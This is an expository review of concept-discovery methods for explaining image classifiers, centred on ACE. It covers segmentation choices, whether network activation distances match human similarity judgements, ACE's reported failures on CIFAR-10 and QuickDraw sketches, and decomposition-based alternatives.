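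Bianchi and colleagues' method, Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), uses the explained network's activations to choose the crops. It groups a layer's detectors by where in the image they respond, which gives three to eight maps per photograph. It runs SLIC on each map instead of on the photograph, picks the segment that best covers the most active area, and crops the rectangle around that segment from the original image. The network then processes each crop at its original size and shape, which is possible because ABC uses only the layers that accept inputs of any size.

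216 participants played a matching game in which they saw one example and chose which of three groups showed the same concept. They scored 94.9% with ABC's concepts and 69.3% with CRAFT's. Better crops may explain only part of this gap. ABC also discards incoherent concepts and merges similar ones, while CRAFT returned its default of ten concepts per class, some of which overlapped, making the game harder. The two methods performed comparably when the researchers deleted concepts from images to test faithfulness.

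All of these experiments used ImageNet photographs. On a drawing, ABC should mostly ignore blank paper if the network does not respond to it. Small images pose a more basic problem. ResNet50, one of the networks tested, reduces the width of its input 32-fold by its last convolutional layer. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so it would shrink to a single position, leaving no map to segment, unless the analyst enlarged it first or used a network designed for small inputs.

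### Segment Anything as a source of segments

Ghorbani and colleagues knew that neural networks could produce more meaningful segments than SLIC, but rejected them in 2019 because they needed a lot of computation and most couldn't work at several resolutions. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) has since largely solved the resolution problem. It outlines objects and their parts, with or without a prompt such as a box around the object. Its developers trained it on 11 million images with 1.1 billion outlines.

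Grobrugge's Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (HU-MCD) combines SAM with input masking. It keeps SAM's finest outlines that cover at least 1% of the image. It then passes both the image and the outline through the network, and at each layer discards values that depend only on pixels outside the segment. The exception is the first layer, which processes the unmasked image because masking there would require padding that could erase the shape of an object such as a tyre. In ResNet50, this lets in a band about three pixels wide around the segment.

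To test whether people understood the concepts, Grobrugge showed 41 participants a photograph with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts rated recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| MCD (an earlier method without segmentation) | 31.2% | 50.3% |

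ACE's 43% is far below the 99% in its original test, where the task was to spot the odd one out among typical examples. Matching a new region to one of five concepts from the same class is harder, and closer to what an analyst does with the concepts. In the faithfulness tests, HU-MCD again performed best, and ACE did little better than random when concepts were added back to a blank image.

HU-MCD changes the segmentation, masking, clustering and importance scores at once, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to SAM. The ten classes were chosen to resemble those of CIFAR-10, but the images were full-size ImageNet photographs, so the results don't show how well the method works on thumbnails. On a 32×32 image, the 1% minimum would admit segments as small as about ten pixels. The three-pixel band would also matter much more, because it would roughly double the area that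 the first layer takes in around a patch 14 pixels across.

*Instance Segmentation of Scene Sketches Using Natural Image Priors* (2025) reports that SAM, paired with an object detector called Grounding DINO, struggles to segment drawings of scenes, though it performs impressively on photographs. Its method adapts the detector to sketches and refines the resulting outlines with depth estimates. SLIC divides the blank paper in drawings into segments, but replacing it with an unmodified SAM would introduce a different problem, because SAM's training on photographs does not carry over well to drawings. SAM may work better on greyscale photographs, which keep the shading that line drawings lack.

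## Whether distances inside a network match human judgements of similarity

ACE assumes that segments with nearby activations also look alike to people. Ghorbani and colleagues support this mainly by citing one paper, which they describe as showing that Euclidean distance in the final layers of networks trained on large datasets is an effective measure of perceptual similarity. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

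1. Distances between activations track how similar images look to people.
2. This holds for the distance that ACE uses, which is plain Euclidean distance in one late layer.
3. It holds for segments cut out of images and enlarged.
4. It holds for the analyst's own images, whatever kind they are.

If all four are true, segments with nearby activations look alike, and a cluster of them should be a concept a person would recognise.

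ACE doesn't depend heavily on this argument for ImageNet photographs, because Ghorbani and colleagues tested the conclusion directly with their odd-one-out task. An analyst who runs ACE on sketches or scans without repeating that test must rely on the argument alone.

### The test behind the assumption

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human judgements of similarity for *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, which Ghorbani and colleagues cite. In the main test, participants saw a 64×64-pixel patch of a photograph with two altered copies, and chose the copy that looked closer to the original. Some copies had simple distortions, such as blur, noise or a shift in colour. Others came from neural networks, including some built for practical tasks such as sharpening video or colouring grey photographs.

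The researchers then checked whether distances inside a network would pick the same copy. Their measure, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), compares two patches *x* and *x*₀ as follows:

*d*(*x*, *x*₀) = Σ<sub>l</sub> (1/*N*<sub>l</sub>) Σ<sub>p</sub> ‖*w*<sub>l</sub> ⊙ (*y*<sub>l,p</sub> − *y*₀<sub>l,p</sub>)‖²

LPIPS passes both patches through the network. At each position *p* in layer *l*, each patch produces a list of activations, one per detector. LPIPS treats each list as a vector and rescales it to length 1, which gives *y* for one patch and *y*₀ for the other. It subtracts one list from the other, multiplies each difference by a weight for that detector (⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication), squares the results and adds them up. It then averages over the *N*<sub>l</sub> positions in the layer and sums over several layers. It uses five layers in AlexNet and five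 in VGG, another early ImageNet classifier.

If every weight is 1, the measure uses the network's activations unchanged and no human judgements. Each term is then 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists, so it depends on the pattern of activation and not its overall strength.

Five people judged each test example. If four of them chose the left copy, a measure that also chose it scored 0.8, and one that chose the other copy scored 0.2. Random guessing therefore averages 0.5, or 50 out of 100. People score below 100 because they sometimes disagree with each other. In the same example, one person's expected agreement with another is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

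| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Another person | 73.9 |
| AlexNet | 68.9 |
| SqueezeNet (a very small classifier) | 68.6 |
| Best network trained without class labels | 68.4 |
| VGG | 67.0 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 64.3 |
| Best classic metric (FSIMc) | 63.8 |
| Pixel-by-pixel difference | 63.2 |

Pixel comparison matches a person's judgements of similarity less often than another person does, and distances inside AlexNet close about half of that gap. The network has to be trained, since an untrained one barely beat the classic metrics, but the training doesn't need class labels. Networks trained on other tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, did about as well as the classifiers.

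The networks did worse on colour than their average scores suggest. On simple distortions, AlexNet scored 70.6 and pixel comparison 59.9, but on the output of colouring programs the scores were 65.0 and 63.5. VGG scored 60.2 on that output, below pixel comparison.

Participants in such a test can choose which aspect of the patches to attend to, so Zhang and colleagues added a second test that leaves less room for choice. They flashed an original and a distorted patch for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Measures that did well on one test also did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93. The first premise is therefore well supported for distorted copies of photographs.

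### Better classifiers can be worse measures

Zhang and colleagues concluded that features that are better at classification and detection also model human similarity judgements better. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, scored 722 ImageNet networks on the same human judgements and found that this is true only of weak classifiers. Agreement with people rose with classification accuracy, peaked among networks with roughly 20% to 40% accuracy, and then fell.

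ResNet-6, which has only six layers, scored 69.1 for agreement with human judgements. ResNet-18 scored 68.5 with an accuracy of 52.0%, and EfficientNet-B5 scored 67.2 with an accuracy of 66.3%. These accuracies are low by ImageNet standards because the networks worked on 64×64 images. Beyond the peak in agreement, the correlation between accuracy and agreement was −0.84.

The same thing happened within single networks during training. ResNet-50's score peaked at 69.7 in the first few passes through the training images and ended at 68.2. Kumar and colleagues reached 70.2 by stopping a ResNet-6 early and averaging its activations over positions. This equals the best score of the networks that Zhang and colleagues had trained on the human judgements.

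Kumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap, but its cause remains unknown. Accurate networks are not simply less sensitive to distortion, and their other layers do not contain better features. Training on fewer classes shrinks the gap but does not close it.

The drop from ResNet-6 to EfficientNet-B5 was 1.9 points, and every standard network still beat an untrained one, so the finding doesn't undermine ACE. It does remove one reason for confidence in the method, the expectation that clusters will look better to people as classifiers improve. Users also can't choose a weaker network to measure similarity unless it is separate from the network being explained.

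### Different objects instead of distorted copies

ACE compares one car's wheel with another car's wheel, or with a door, a road or a face, but never with a blurred copy of the same wheel. People can find two different things alike in some respects and unlike in others. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem when they ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. They used 64×64 patches partly to keep the meaning of the image from influencing people's answers. ACE needs to take meaning into account, because it should put two wheels with different hubcaps in the same cluster.

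A measure can do well on Zhang and colleagues' test without any information about objects. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) describes one that uses no neural network and no training data. For each pixel, the measure finds the weights that best predict nearby pixel values from their neighbours, then compares two images by comparing these weights. Averaged over the six sets of test images, it scores about 68.4, which is above VGG and half a point below AlexNet. There is no reason to expect this measure to group wheels with wheels, so AlexNet's similar score is weak evidence that AlexNet's distances do.

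Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, ran a test closer to ACE's task. They used 1.46 million answers from people who had seen photographs of three different objects, drawn from 1,854 kinds, and picked the odd one out. For each network, they found the two photographs with the highest cosine similarity and counted the third as the odd one out. Guessing matches the human answer 33% of the time, and no method can exceed about 67% because people disagree on triplets such as knife, table and candelabra.

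ImageNet accuracy had almost no relation to agreement with people (a correlation of 0.10), although it correlated strongly with success on a similar task in which broad category labels defined the right answer. Network design also made little difference to agreement with people. The training task and training images mattered much more. Networks trained on captioned images, or on collections larger and more varied than ImageNet, agreed with people substantially better than networks trained on ImageNet alone. Inception-V3, the network used in ACE's main experiments, belongs to the group trained on ImageNet alone.

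The networks' agreement with people also varied by subject, and was fairly good for food and animals but poor for sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. ACE's clusters for a class such as "zebra" may therefore be more trustworthy than its clusters for "basketball", though Muttenthaler and colleagues tested photographs of whole objects, not the segments that ACE clusters.

How closely a network matches human similarity judgements also depends on the test, so a claim that its distances "match human perception" means little unless the test is specified. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared networks' agreement with people across several tests. Agreement on the paper's own learning tasks correlated at 0.54 with agreement on the odd-one-out answers, even though both used the same images and the tasks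 had been built from those answers. Agreement on the learning tasks correlated at 0.35 with agreement on an independent set of similarity judgements, did not correlate with agreement on a fine-grained two-choice test, and correlated at −0.48 with a measure of whether networks rely on the same pixels as people.

### One layer, plain distance and enlarged segments

Using a single late layer is the best-supported of ACE's choices. Kumar and colleagues found that the third of four stages gave the best score for distorted patches in ResNets of every depth they compared. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights in LPIPS to human answers, about 80% of the weights in AlexNet's first layer became zero, but only 28% of those in its fifth. Muttenthaler and colleagues got the best agreement for different objects from the last layers. ACE's segments include both plain textures and recognisable parts,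 so Ghorbani and colleagues' choice of a layer somewhat before the end is a reasonable compromise.

ACE's use of plain Euclidean distance is harder to defend. LPIPS rescales each list of activations to length 1, and the cosine similarity used by Muttenthaler and colleagues also ignores length. Ghorbani and colleagues describe no such step, so in ACE the overall strength of the activations also affects the distance.

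An invented example with two detectors, one for stripes and one for dots, shows why this could matter for segments. Suppose that ACE averages activations over all positions, as its released code does by default, and that the grey filling contributes nothing. A patch of stripes that fills its box gives average activations of (8, 4). A narrow strip of the same stripes fills a quarter of its box and gives (2, 1), while a narrow strip of dots gives (1, 2).

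| Pair of segments | Euclidean distance | Squared distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Wide stripes and narrow stripes | 6.7 | 0 |
| Narrow stripes and narrow dots | 1.4 | 0.4 |

With plain distance, the narrow stripes are much closer to the dots than to the other stripes, because both narrow segments have weak activations. Rescaling reverses this. The effect may be smaller in a real layer, which has hundreds of detectors or more, and where grey areas produce some activation. But irregular segments vary widely in how much of their box they fill, and the human tests of LPIPS don't cover this case, since every patch filled the whole square.

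Some evidence supports averaging over positions. LPIPS compares the top left of one patch with the top left of the other, which suits two copies of the same picture but not two wheels in different places. Kumar and colleagues instead averaged each detector's output over all positions before comparing patches. The score for ResNet-6 rose from 69.1 to 69.7, even though the patches' contents mostly lined up.

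ACE's segments also differ from the images in these studies because ACE has to enlarge them. Kumar and colleagues considered enlarging their 64×64 patches to suit ordinary ImageNet networks, but trained networks on 64×64 images instead, because enlarging could blur or remove the details that people had judged. Networks trained at high resolution showed the same pattern of results, but with significantly lower scores.

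Even if distances matched human judgements perfectly, the clusters might not be natural groups. K-means returns 25 clusters however many natural groups the segments form, and it assigns a segment that resembles nothing else to the nearest centre. ACE's pruning removes many such segments, so the clusters' tidiness is only partly due to the quality of the distances.

### Measures trained on human judgements

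If a classifier's distances match human judgements only roughly, they can be adjusted using more human answers. LPIPS makes a small adjustment of this kind by fitting a set of weights, which raised AlexNet's score from 68.9 to 69.8. Zhang and colleagues also retrained the whole network on the human answers. This helped with the kinds of distortion in the training set, but AlexNet's score on the output of practical programs fell from 65.0 to 64.3. Fitting human answers more closely on one set of images can therefore make a measure worse on another.

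Later work collected human judgements of more than distortion. *DreamSim* (2023), by Fu, Tamir and colleagues, argues that earlier measures compare colours and textures but miss layout, pose and content. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make sets of three pictures that share a subject but vary in pose, perspective, colour or the number of items. People chose which of two pictures was more similar to the third, and the researchers kept about 20,000 sets on which everyone agreed. They then adjusted large pretrained networks to reproduce these choices.

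This is closer to what ACE needs, since two examples of a concept usually share a subject and differ in pose or colour. But according to *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, the thesis version of the work, the resulting measure depends heavily on foreground objects, and many of ACE's segments are grass, sky or asphalt with no foreground object.

Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, tested whether training networks to match human judgements of similarity also improves them at other tasks. They adjusted several general-purpose networks, including CLIP and DINO, on the DreamSim judgements. The adjusted versions were better at counting objects in 35 of 36 comparisons and at dividing images into labelled regions in 16 of 20, but they were worse at classifying ordinary photographs. Judgements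 about pose and layout helped more than judgements about distortions or broad object categories.

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports a similar trade-off with the odd-one-out answers. A simple linear transformation can bring a network's activations closer to human choices, but the researchers found that closer agreement could make the activations less useful for other tasks. They proposed a second transformation in response.

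Human-adjusted measures also do not suit every task equally well. In *CLPIPS* (Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026), 20 people tried to recreate target pictures with an image generator and then ranked their attempts by similarity to the target. Standard LPIPS reproduced these rankings only moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Refitting its weights to the participants' rankings raised this to 0.52. The researchers suspect that LPIPS gives weight to fine texture that people ignored in this task. They did not directly test whether the new weights carry over to unseen images.

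Replacing ACE's similarity network with DreamSim would probably make the clusters look more uniform to people. But the clusters would then show which segments people find alike, and the explained network may group them differently. If that network treats dry grass and lion fur as the same thing, ACE can reveal the confusion only by using the network's own distances, because a measure adjusted to human judgements would separate the two. TCAV would still score each cluster using the explained network, so the ranking would partly reflect that network's behaviour, but the clusters themselves would not.

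Clustering twice, once with each kind of distance, might help show whether an incoherent cluster is an error of the method or a real difference between the network and people. A group that appears only with the explained network's distances may reflect a real difference, but it could also result from the grey filling or the enlargement.

### Charts, drawings and greyscale images

The studies described so far tested the fourth premise only on photographs or realistic generated pictures. In *Seeing Eye to AI?*, Long, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2025) tested it on charts, which, like line drawings, consist of simple marks on a mostly blank background.

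Their first experiment closely resembles ACE's procedure. In an earlier study, 18 people had sorted 247 scatterplots into groups by appearance. Long and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of plots using networks trained on ImageNet, used these distances to cluster the plots into 20 groups, and compared these clusters with the people's groups. The best networks beat a classic metric on three of four measures of agreement, by 14% on average, even though other researchers had tuned that metric on the same scatterplots. The last or second-to-last layer usually did best, and the last layer alone seemed sufficient.

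The result depended on what the network had learned. Networks with random weights matched human judgements about as poorly as pixel comparison did. So did a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, perhaps because such a deep network learns only shallow features from such small images. ACE normally uses the distances of the network it is run on, so those distances may not match human judgements if the network was trained on small images.

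Agreement was weaker in the second experiment, which used existing human judgements of single marks: ten colours, ten circles of different sizes and ten simple shapes such as crosses, squares and triangles. Distances in the networks matched human judgements of size almost perfectly in one of the five tasks. For colour, trained networks did only slightly better than untrained ones. For shape, the rank correlations with human judgements ranged from about −0.25 to 0.5. People judged a shape and a rotated copy of it to be similar, but the networks' distances did not reflect this. Training on artistically restyled ImageNet pictures, which should push networks to rely on shape, gave no clear improvement.

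These results have mixed implications for sketches. Features learned from photographs seem to capture a scatterplot's overall texture, which depends on how dense the points are and how they spread. But a segment of a line drawing is often just a stroke or two, so it resembles a single mark much more than a scatterplot. The curve of a cat's ear may appear at any angle, and if rotation changes the activations as much as it did for simple shapes, ACE will tend to split one kind of stroke into several clusters. This is an inference from results on charts, since Long and colleagues did not test sketches.

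Some researchers apply LPIPS to sketches as if it were already known to match human judgements of them. Rathore, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FoCUS*, used an image generator to turn photographs of birds, cars and aircraft into paintings and sketches, then checked the results by eye and with automatic measures. LPIPS distances from the photographs, based on AlexNet, ranged from 0.43 to 0.50 for sketches and from 0.46 to 0.56 for paintings. They concluded that sketches preserve more of the original structure than paintings do, and that both remain faithful to the content.

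The same paper also reports the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using a network's activations and gives the opposite order. For birds, the FID was 160 between photographs and sketches and 55 between photographs and paintings, and cars and aircraft showed the same pattern. The two measures can disagree because LPIPS compares each picture with its own restyled version, while FID compares collections. Which version is closer to the photograph therefore depends on the measure, and neither measure shows which version people would find more similar. An LPIPS distance of 0.45 between a photograph and a sketch has no established meaning in terms of human judgement.

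Network distances are probably more reliable for greyscale photographs, which keep their texture and shading, and the weakness with colour can't distort a comparison between two grey images. X-rays and microscope images are also often grey, but their contents are unlike anything in ImageNet, so we can't assume the distances are as reliable for them.

The scatterplot study needed only 18 people to sort a few hundred pictures. An analyst with unusual images, such as sketches or scans, could repeat the exercise with segments of those images before clustering, to check whether the chosen network's distances are good enough for them.

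## ACE on CIFAR-10 photographs and QuickDraw sketches

In a supplement to *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc report running ACE on CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw. Most of the clusters made no sense to them. They think the networks measured similarity badly because they were trained only on these small images. That may be right, but the experiment changed several other things too. It also can't show whether the clusters were errors or accurately reflected what the networks represent as similar.

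### How the researchers ran ACE

Parekh and colleagues used the official ACE code on two classifiers built on ResNet18, an 18-layer network. One was trained on CIFAR-10 and classified 84.7% of test images correctly, and the other was trained on ten QuickDraw classes and reached 85.3%. Both served as baselines for FLINT, their own method, which trains a classifier and its concepts together. They report that ACE did no better on FLINT's classifiers.

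The activations came from the seventh of eight convolutional blocks. Ghorbani and colleagues also chose a late but not final layer for ImageNet.

Parekh and colleagues used one size of segment instead of three because the images were small. They tried 3 to 15 segments per image and chose 5, because the higher numbers often produced segments too small to be meaningful. They also tried 5 to 25 clusters and chose 12, because they had fewer segments to group.

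| Setting | ACE on ImageNet | ACE on CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw |
|---|---|---|
| Images per class | 50 | 100 |
| Segments per image | 15, 50 and 80 | 5 |
| Segments per class | 7,250 | 500 |
| Average share of the image | 1.25% to 6.7% | 20% |
| Enlargement per side | 3.9 to 8.9 times | 2.2 times |
| Clusters | 25 | 12 |
| Average cluster before pruning | 290 segments | 42 segments |

The enlargement was milder than on ImageNet, so the size of the segments is a more likely cause of the problem. An average segment covered three times as much of the picture as ACE's coarsest segments do on ImageNet. A segment that covers a fifth of a CIFAR-10 photograph will often contain part of an animal and part of the background, and no similarity measure can sort such segments into clean groups.

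### What the clusters contained

Parekh and colleagues show pictures for three classes from each dataset. For each class, they show the three concepts with the highest TCAV scores and four segments for each concept.

On CIFAR-10 they found almost no consistency within any concept. Patches of background shared clusters with unrelated parts of the object.

On QuickDraw, the problems began earlier, at segmentation. SLIC, which divides the images into segments, mostly returned either empty space or a large chunk of the drawing, and the resulting concepts were mostly meaningless. A slight exception was the third concept for "ant", where two of the four segments show a flat blob with small tentacles, presumably an ant's body and legs.

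These odd mixtures were the top-ranked concepts, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues found that incoherent clusters on ImageNet had low TCAV scores or none. The small networks may actually respond to the mixtures, or the scores may be wrong because TCAV would again have compared enlarged cut-outs with whole images.

The evidence is thin. The pictures show 36 segments per dataset, out of about 1,500 for the three classes. Parekh and colleagues don't explain how they chose the classes or segments, and they report no measure of coherence. They asked 20 people to judge FLINT's concepts on QuickDraw, but nobody outside the team judged ACE's. They were also promoting a competing method, and their main paper cites this experiment to support the claim that ACE has limited applicability.

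Still, they used the official code, tried a range of settings and published the pictures, so readers can check the strong claim of "almost no consistency". The failure is probably real, at least for this way of running ACE, but its cause is much less certain.

### The researchers' explanation

Parekh and colleagues argue that a network's ability to judge which segments look alike to people is special, and that earlier work had demonstrated it only for certain networks trained on ImageNet. They see no reason to expect it from a network trained on CIFAR-10 or QuickDraw, especially for segments whose scale and proportions have changed. They also attribute the results on sketches partly to the segmentation, which fails on sparse greyscale drawings.

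The scatterplot study by Long and colleagues gives this explanation some support, since a network trained on CIFAR-10 did about as poorly there as pixel comparison. But networks trained on small images can still produce good distances. Kumar and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels, and the resulting distances matched people's judgments of distorted patches well. The variety of the training images may therefore matter more than their size, though a 64×64 image still has four times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

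The experiment can't isolate the similarity network as the cause because it differed from ACE on ImageNet in its training images, network design, resolution and segmentation. Clustering the same segments with an ImageNet network would have been the obvious check, but Parekh and colleagues don't report doing this.

The software may be part of the reason. In the code released by Ghorbani and colleagues, a user with a custom network writes one wrapper that supplies both the activations for clustering and the gradients for TCAV. Using different networks for clustering and scoring would require changing the code.

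For another part of their work, Parekh and colleagues took a ResNet18 with ImageNet weights and trained it further on 224×224-pixel photographs of birds. They report no ACE results for this network, which would have made a useful control. Sensible clusters would have shown that they could get ACE to work when the images and the network resembled those in the original ACE experiments.

### Pruning and grey filling at this scale

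ACE's limit of 40 segments per cluster removes about six in every seven segments on ImageNet. With 100 images, 5 segments per image and 12 clusters, the average cluster has only about 42 segments. Parekh and colleagues don't say whether they changed the limit. If they left it at 40, clusters of equal size would lose about two segments each, or 4% of the total.

Real clusters vary in size, but this doesn't help much. If one QuickDraw cluster held 150 segments of blank paper and the other eleven split the remaining 350 segments evenly, about 32 each, pruning would discard 110 blank segments and leave the other clusters untouched.

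The incoherent CIFAR-10 clusters therefore can't be fairly compared with the coherent ImageNet ones. A rule as strict as ImageNet's would keep about 6 of every 42 segments, too few for TCAV, which needs 10 to 20 examples. The better remedy is to use about 700 images per class, which would give clusters averaging 290 segments, as on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has enough images for this, with 5,000 training photographs per class.

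The rules for deleting rare or small clusters cause a different problem, because the version Ghorbani and colleagues published ties the size limits to the number of images. To be kept, a cluster must, at a minimum, either come from more than half of the images or contain more segments than there are images. With 100 images, an average cluster of 42 segments meets neither condition, so the published rules would delete it and keep only unusually large clusters, which may be the most mixed. The code may use other thresholds, however. Its example command sets "min_imgs" to 30, but the instructions don't explain this setting.

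If Parekh and colleagues kept ACE's default mid-grey filling around the segments, it may have caused more trouble for the sketches than for the photographs. The QuickDraw network took pixel values between 0 and 1 without rescaling them further, so the grey would enter it as 0.46, about halfway between ink and paper, which is a strong signal over a large area. The CIFAR-10 network subtracts an average colour first, which brings the grey much closer to zero.

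### Other uses of ACE on drawn or simple images

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. *CEIR* (2023) displays concepts for individual CIFAR-10 photographs, but it uses CLIP, a large network trained on captioned images. It therefore doesn't show how well a small network's own distances would work.

*Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)* (Jain, 2023) comes closest to the missing comparison. Each image shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 5, side by side, and the task is to predict their sum. Jain segmented the images with SLIC at three resolutions and clustered the segments twice, once using a pretrained GoogLeNet and once using a small network trained on the sums. Jain then used the clusters as labels to train a new classifier, which predicts the concepts in an image and uses them to predict the sum. Concept alignment measures how well a classifier's internal concepts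 correspond to the actual digits.

| Source of the distances | Concept alignment | Correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GoogLeNet | 0.96 | 94.7% |
| Small network trained on the sums | 0.79 | 89.8% |
| None (an ordinary network without concepts) | 0.95 | 92.8% |

The pretrained network did better on both measures. Jain explains this much as Parekh and colleagues do, saying that a very basic network trained on a very limited task can't be expected to measure similarity the way people judge it. The result also suggests that ACE can work on some drawings when the distances are good, although a handwritten digit is much simpler than a sketch of a cow.

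The ordinary network's alignment of 0.95 complicates this explanation, because it shows that training on the sums was enough to represent the digits well in whole images. Clustering cut-outs with a similar network lost much of that alignment. The weak point may therefore be how small networks respond to enlarged fragments rather than what they have learned about digits.

The other complication is that the main result reversed with a stricter classifier, which represents each concept by a single number instead of a list of numbers. The small network's clusters then led to 78.1% correct sums and GoogLeNet's to 73.5%. The two similarity networks also differed in size and design, not just training. Jain's experiment is thus moderate evidence that a pretrained network gives more useful clusters on simple drawings. It doesn't measure whether the segments in a cluster look alike.

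ACE can also produce groups that are coherent but wrong. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Yeh, Kim and colleagues generated pictures containing up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours, and made the labels depend on only five of the shapes. They then ran several discovery methods. For each method, eight people saw ten examples of each discovered concept and picked the shape that the examples had in common.

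When ACE used its usual kind of segments, people gave the majority answer for 4.75 of the five concepts on average, so they nearly always agreed on what the concepts showed. But they identified only 2.75 of the five shapes that mattered. Yeh and colleagues found that the weaker methods often returned the same shape more than once, or shapes with no influence on the labels. The TCAV ranking may be partly responsible, because some labels depended on whether exactly one of two shapes was present, and a score based on small steps in one direction can miss such a rule.

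Simple artificial pictures therefore don't always produce incoherent clusters, but solid coloured shapes are much easier to cut out than QuickDraw's thin grey lines.

ACE can also fail on full-size photographs. In Grobrugge's study, people recognised fewer than half of ACE's concepts on ImageNet. They described each concept they recognised in one or two words, and descriptions of the same concept were only slightly more similar in meaning (0.39 on average) than descriptions of different concepts in the same class (0.29). Some of the incoherence on CIFAR-10 might therefore have appeared even with a better network and larger images.

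### Whether the method or the network is at fault

A cluster that looks like a failure to a person may still describe the network accurately. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 cluster mixes frog skin, leaves and muddy water. The network only has to tell frogs from nine other classes, including ships, trucks and aeroplanes, and this may not require distinguishing frogs from their surroundings. If the network uses all three as evidence for "frog", an analyst who discards the cluster loses a real finding.

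Ghorbani and colleagues raised this possibility for the few incoherent clusters they saw on ImageNet but did not resolve it. Grobrugge raises it for a newer method and also leaves it unresolved.

On both this reading and the one that Parekh and colleagues prefer, the small network's distances differ from human judgements. The readings differ on whether that is a defect. It is a defect if the aim is to find patterns that people recognise, but it may be what the analyst is looking for if the aim is to learn how the network sorts images. Clustering with an ImageNet network would probably give tidier groups whichever reading is right, so that check could confirm the mismatch but couldn't settle whether it is a defect.

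FLINT finds concepts in the same kinds of network without segments, k-means or grey filling. When Parekh and colleagues removed the requirement that FLINT's concepts be able to rebuild the image, most of the concepts no longer showed a consistent pattern. This is some indirect evidence that concepts useful to a classifier need not look consistent to people, even when ACE is not used to find them.

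However, with the requirement restored, FLINT found patterns that the researchers considered meaningful in the same two fixed classifiers on which ACE had failed. The activations therefore contained recognisable patterns, although FLINT needed the requirement to find them.

The choice of layer is a third possible explanation. When Parekh and colleagues connected FLINT to the last block of the network, each image activated only one concept and each concept belonged to a single class. Activations that late seem to encode little besides the class. If the same is true of the block before the last, ACE may have little to distinguish segments by, because it clusters segments from one class at a time. K-means would still divide them into 12 groups, but these would be close to arbitrary and would reflect neither what people find alike nor any distinction that the network makes.

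The method is the more likely cause of the QuickDraw results. If the segments are blank paper or most of a drawing, the network never receives an ear or a leg on its own, so the clusters can't show how it treats such parts. The CIFAR-10 results could fit any of these explanations.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Three comparisons would separate the effects of the changes that the original experiment made at the same time. In each comparison, people would judge the clusters using the odd-one-out task from the ImageNet study.

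| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| The same CIFAR-10 segments, clustered with the CIFAR-10 network and with an ImageNet network | The similarity network |
| The same ImageNet photographs at full size and after shrinking to 32×32, with one network throughout | The loss of detail |
| SLIC segments and hand-drawn segments of the same images, with one network throughout | The segmentation |

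QuickDraw's pen strokes could be a convenient substitute for hand-drawn segments. *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017) explains that the dataset can represent each drawing as a list of pen movements, which marks every point where the pen leaves the paper. An analyst could treat each stroke as a segment and avoid blank tiles. The strokes would not always match parts of the object, since players have less than 20 seconds and may draw a whole outline without lifting the pen.

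Testing whether an incoherent cluster reflects the network's behaviour requires changing images and measuring how the scores respond. An analyst could replace one patch in a photograph of a frog with another from the same cluster, record how much the frog score changes, and then repeat this with patches from other clusters. Both kinds of swap leave visible edges, so the edges should not bias the comparison. If the network treats skin, leaves and water alike, swaps within the cluster should change the score much less than swaps between clusters. If there is no difference, the cluster is probably an artefact.

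Another check would be to cluster the CIFAR-10 segments twice, once with ACE's cropping and grey filling and once with the input masking that Grobrugge used. Comparing the results would show which groups depend on the grey or the enlargement. A simpler check would be to paint every segment one flat colour and keep its outline. Segments that still fall into the same clusters are grouped by shape.

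Retraining the network from a different random start would only partly test whether the clusters reflect real patterns. Clusters that failed to reappear would be suspect, but an artefact could reappear as reliably as a real pattern, because the grey filling and the blank paper would be the same in every run.

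## Finding concepts by decomposing the network's own activations

ACE puts each segment in exactly one group, and the quality of the groups depends on how well the distances between activations match human judgement. A second family of methods breaks each list of activations into a sum of parts and treats the parts as concepts. An analyst can measure how much information this decomposition loses without checking that match.

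### One formula for several methods

Write the activations as a table *A*, with one row for each piece of image and one column for each detector. A decomposition approximates this table as

*A* ≈ *Z* *D*

Each row of the dictionary *D* is the direction of one concept, and the codes *Z* give the amount of each concept in each piece of image. The analyst chooses the number of concepts, and a program looks for the *Z* and *D* that minimise the squared differences between *A* and *ZD*. K-means, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) all do this under different constraints.

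| Method | Constraint | Meaning of a code |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of *Z* contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | The piece belongs to this cluster |
| PCA | The rows of *D* are perpendicular, and numbers can be negative | How far the piece lies above or below the average in this direction |
| NMF | No number in *Z* or *D* is negative | How much of the concept the piece contains |

Sparse autoencoders fit the same formula, with a much larger dictionary and few codes active at a time.

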